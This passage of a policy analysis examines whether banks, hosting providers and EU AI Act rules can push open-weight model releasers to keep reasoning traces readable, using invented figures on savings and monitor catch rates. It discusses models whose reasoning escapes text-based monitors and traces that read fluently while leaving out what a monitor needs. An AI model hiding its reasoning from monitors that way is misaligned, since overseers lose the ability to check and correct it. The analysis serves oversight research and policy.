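If the hypothetical bank refuses the new model, it can keep running the old one because it already has the weights. It doesn't need to complain or look for another supplier. The releaser sees at most one fewer download, and download counts don't show who the users are.

If the bank keeps the old model, it also gives up more savings and capability with each new generation, while the value of the old model's trace stays about the same. A bank that turns down savings of $10,000 a month this year may not turn down $30,000 next year.

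Releasers that sell hosting can see more clearly what deployers need. Thinking Machines offers Inkling 2 Mini on Tinker, its own platform for running and customising models, so it can see when customers leave and ask them why. It would still have to weigh the revenue from those customers against the savings.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a releaser takes in $10 million a month from hosting and spends $4 million of it on computing. A design that cut computing by 58 percent, as looping did for Thinking Machines, would lower that spending to about $1.7 million and raise profit from $6 million to $8.3 million. If prices stayed the same, the releaser would have to lose more than 28 percent of its business before switching reduced its profit. If competition forced it to lower prices, it would keep less of the saving, but the lower prices would give customers a stronger reason to stay.

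Public comparisons add to the pressure on releasers to compete on price and capability. Artificial Analysis's article on Inkling 2 Mini covers the model's score, size, cost, speed and computing, all of which a releaser can advertise. If a monitorability score were published, deployers could use it to choose a model without running their own experiments, and releasers could see that monitorability mattered to them.

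Some deployers may welcome looped transformers. Wang (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Model to 'Think'?*, writes about them for Fin, a company that sells a customer-service agent, and introduces a paper on them by Fin's researchers. Fin's research interest fits the hypothetical chatbot operator better than the bank, but it isn't a purchasing decision.

The best-documented pressure on a developer came from safety researchers and concerned a closed model. In September 2026, after reports that OpenAI's Astra was looped, several experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. Pachocki had written that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability", according to TNW's *Astra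 appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The episode shows that criticism can get a public response from a developer's leadership, but not that customers can get one too.

### Whether the EU AI Act requires a trace

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The EU has postponed this requirement to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

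According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must make the system's functioning traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. People must be able to use them to identify risks, track the system after it goes on the market and monitor its operation. Article 13 requires the provider to explain to deployers how to collect and interpret the logs. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* reports that Articles 19 and 26 also require logs to be kept for at least six months, though financial firms can include them in records they already keep.

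A reasoning trace could count as part of a log because software can record it automatically and it may help someone identify a risk. Help Net Security notes that the Act prescribes no particular format or fields, so a company could include the trace or leave it out. The privacy blog datenschutz notizen describes logs as chronological records of events, actions and relevant inputs. *Record-Keeping*, appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, treats a log of each use of the model, with information about it, as the main tool for meeting Article 12.

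For a loan decision, a bank could record the application, the model version, each tool call, the recommendation and the name of the employee who approved it. That record would let an investigator reconstruct what happened without any reasoning text. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether it is enough, but the wording of Article 12 does not obviously require a readable trace.

Even critics of current logging don't necessarily want more of the model's reasoning logged. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI do together. It emphasises failures such as unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight. A better record of who checked the agent's work would help with those, even if the model reasoned in vectors rather than readable text.

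Oversight under Article 26 gives deployers a somewhat stronger reason to want readable reasoning. An employee deciding whether to overrule an agent would find its reasoning useful, so a bank might reasonably prefer a model that provides it. But a short explanation in the answer could meet the same need, and the bank's lawyers may be wary of storing traces for six months when they are full of guesses about customers.

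The postponement weakens whatever pressure the Act creates, because by December 2027 newer models will probably have replaced many of those that releasers are designing now. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models affects developers sooner. TNW reports that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a report with five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. TNW points out that only inputs and outputs remain when a model's reasoning is no longer in text.

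### What buyers and hosts could demand

A contract can be more specific than the Act. A bank's tender might require the model to reason in English and return its full trace. Ouro with eight passes would probably meet that requirement, so the bank would have to specify a result to protect its monitor. For example, the tender could require that the monitor catch at least 80 percent of planted influences with a false alarm rate below 1 percent, and that the supplier repeat the test for every new version.

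The bank would also need someone to negotiate with. AAIF explains that for high-risk systems, the Act requires written agreements on the information and technical help that the system's provider needs from its suppliers. The provider of a loan-processing agent could use such an agreement to ask its suppliers for monitorability results. But a company that downloads free weights usually accepts a standard licence, and the releaser may not know that the company exists.

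A large hosting provider could ask more of a releaser than most of the provider's customers could, because releasers want their models to be easy to rent. The provider might refuse to list models without readable reasoning, or label those that pass a monitoring test. It would risk losing business to a competitor that hosted everything. But providers usually charge by the token, so they would bill less for a model that moved its reasoning out of the text unless they raised the price per token.

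### The case for influence

The best argument that deployers' needs influence releasers is that a releaser that made its model's reasoning unreadable would give up one of its few advantages over closed competitors. In the Artificial Analysis comparison, OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna scored 28 on the index for $0.15 per task, while the open-weight Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 for $0.59. A company that cared only about price and test scores would choose Luna, so one that still chooses an open-weight model presumably wants something else, such as control over its data, the freedom to train the model further or a full reasoning trace.

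The releaser may also lose little by keeping the text readable. Thinking Machines made a large saving from looping, and its model still wrote legible traces. If another design could save a little more by removing the text, deployers' demand would have to outweigh only that additional saving. A few banks and hospitals might be enough if they paid for much of the releaser's hosting, especially since a text-free model would also force everyone to change their software. Mistral promised regulated customers traceable reasoning, which suggests that at least one releaser thought this demand was worth competing for.

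### The case against

Deployers' demand for reasoning they can monitor mostly preserves readable text. A releaser can satisfy it with a model that writes fluent English but leaves out what a monitor needs, and most deployers will never run the test that would reveal the omission. Those that do can keep using their old weights without telling the releaser.

If open-weight models keep reasoning in readable text, deployers may not be the cause. Models learn ordinary language from human writing, releasers use reasoning traces to train smaller models, and some releasers want to monitor their own systems. Any of these could keep the text readable even if no deployer asked for it.

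Gradual change is the hardest problem for deployers to respond to. Suppose each new model brings the invented bank another $10,000 a month in savings and better results, but its monitor catches a quarter less than it did with the previous model. The bank would accept the first model because the $7,500 of protection it loses is less than what it gains, and it would lose even less protection with each of the next two. After three releases, its monitor would catch only 42 percent of what it originally did. Because the bank would accept all three models, the releaser would see no lost sales.
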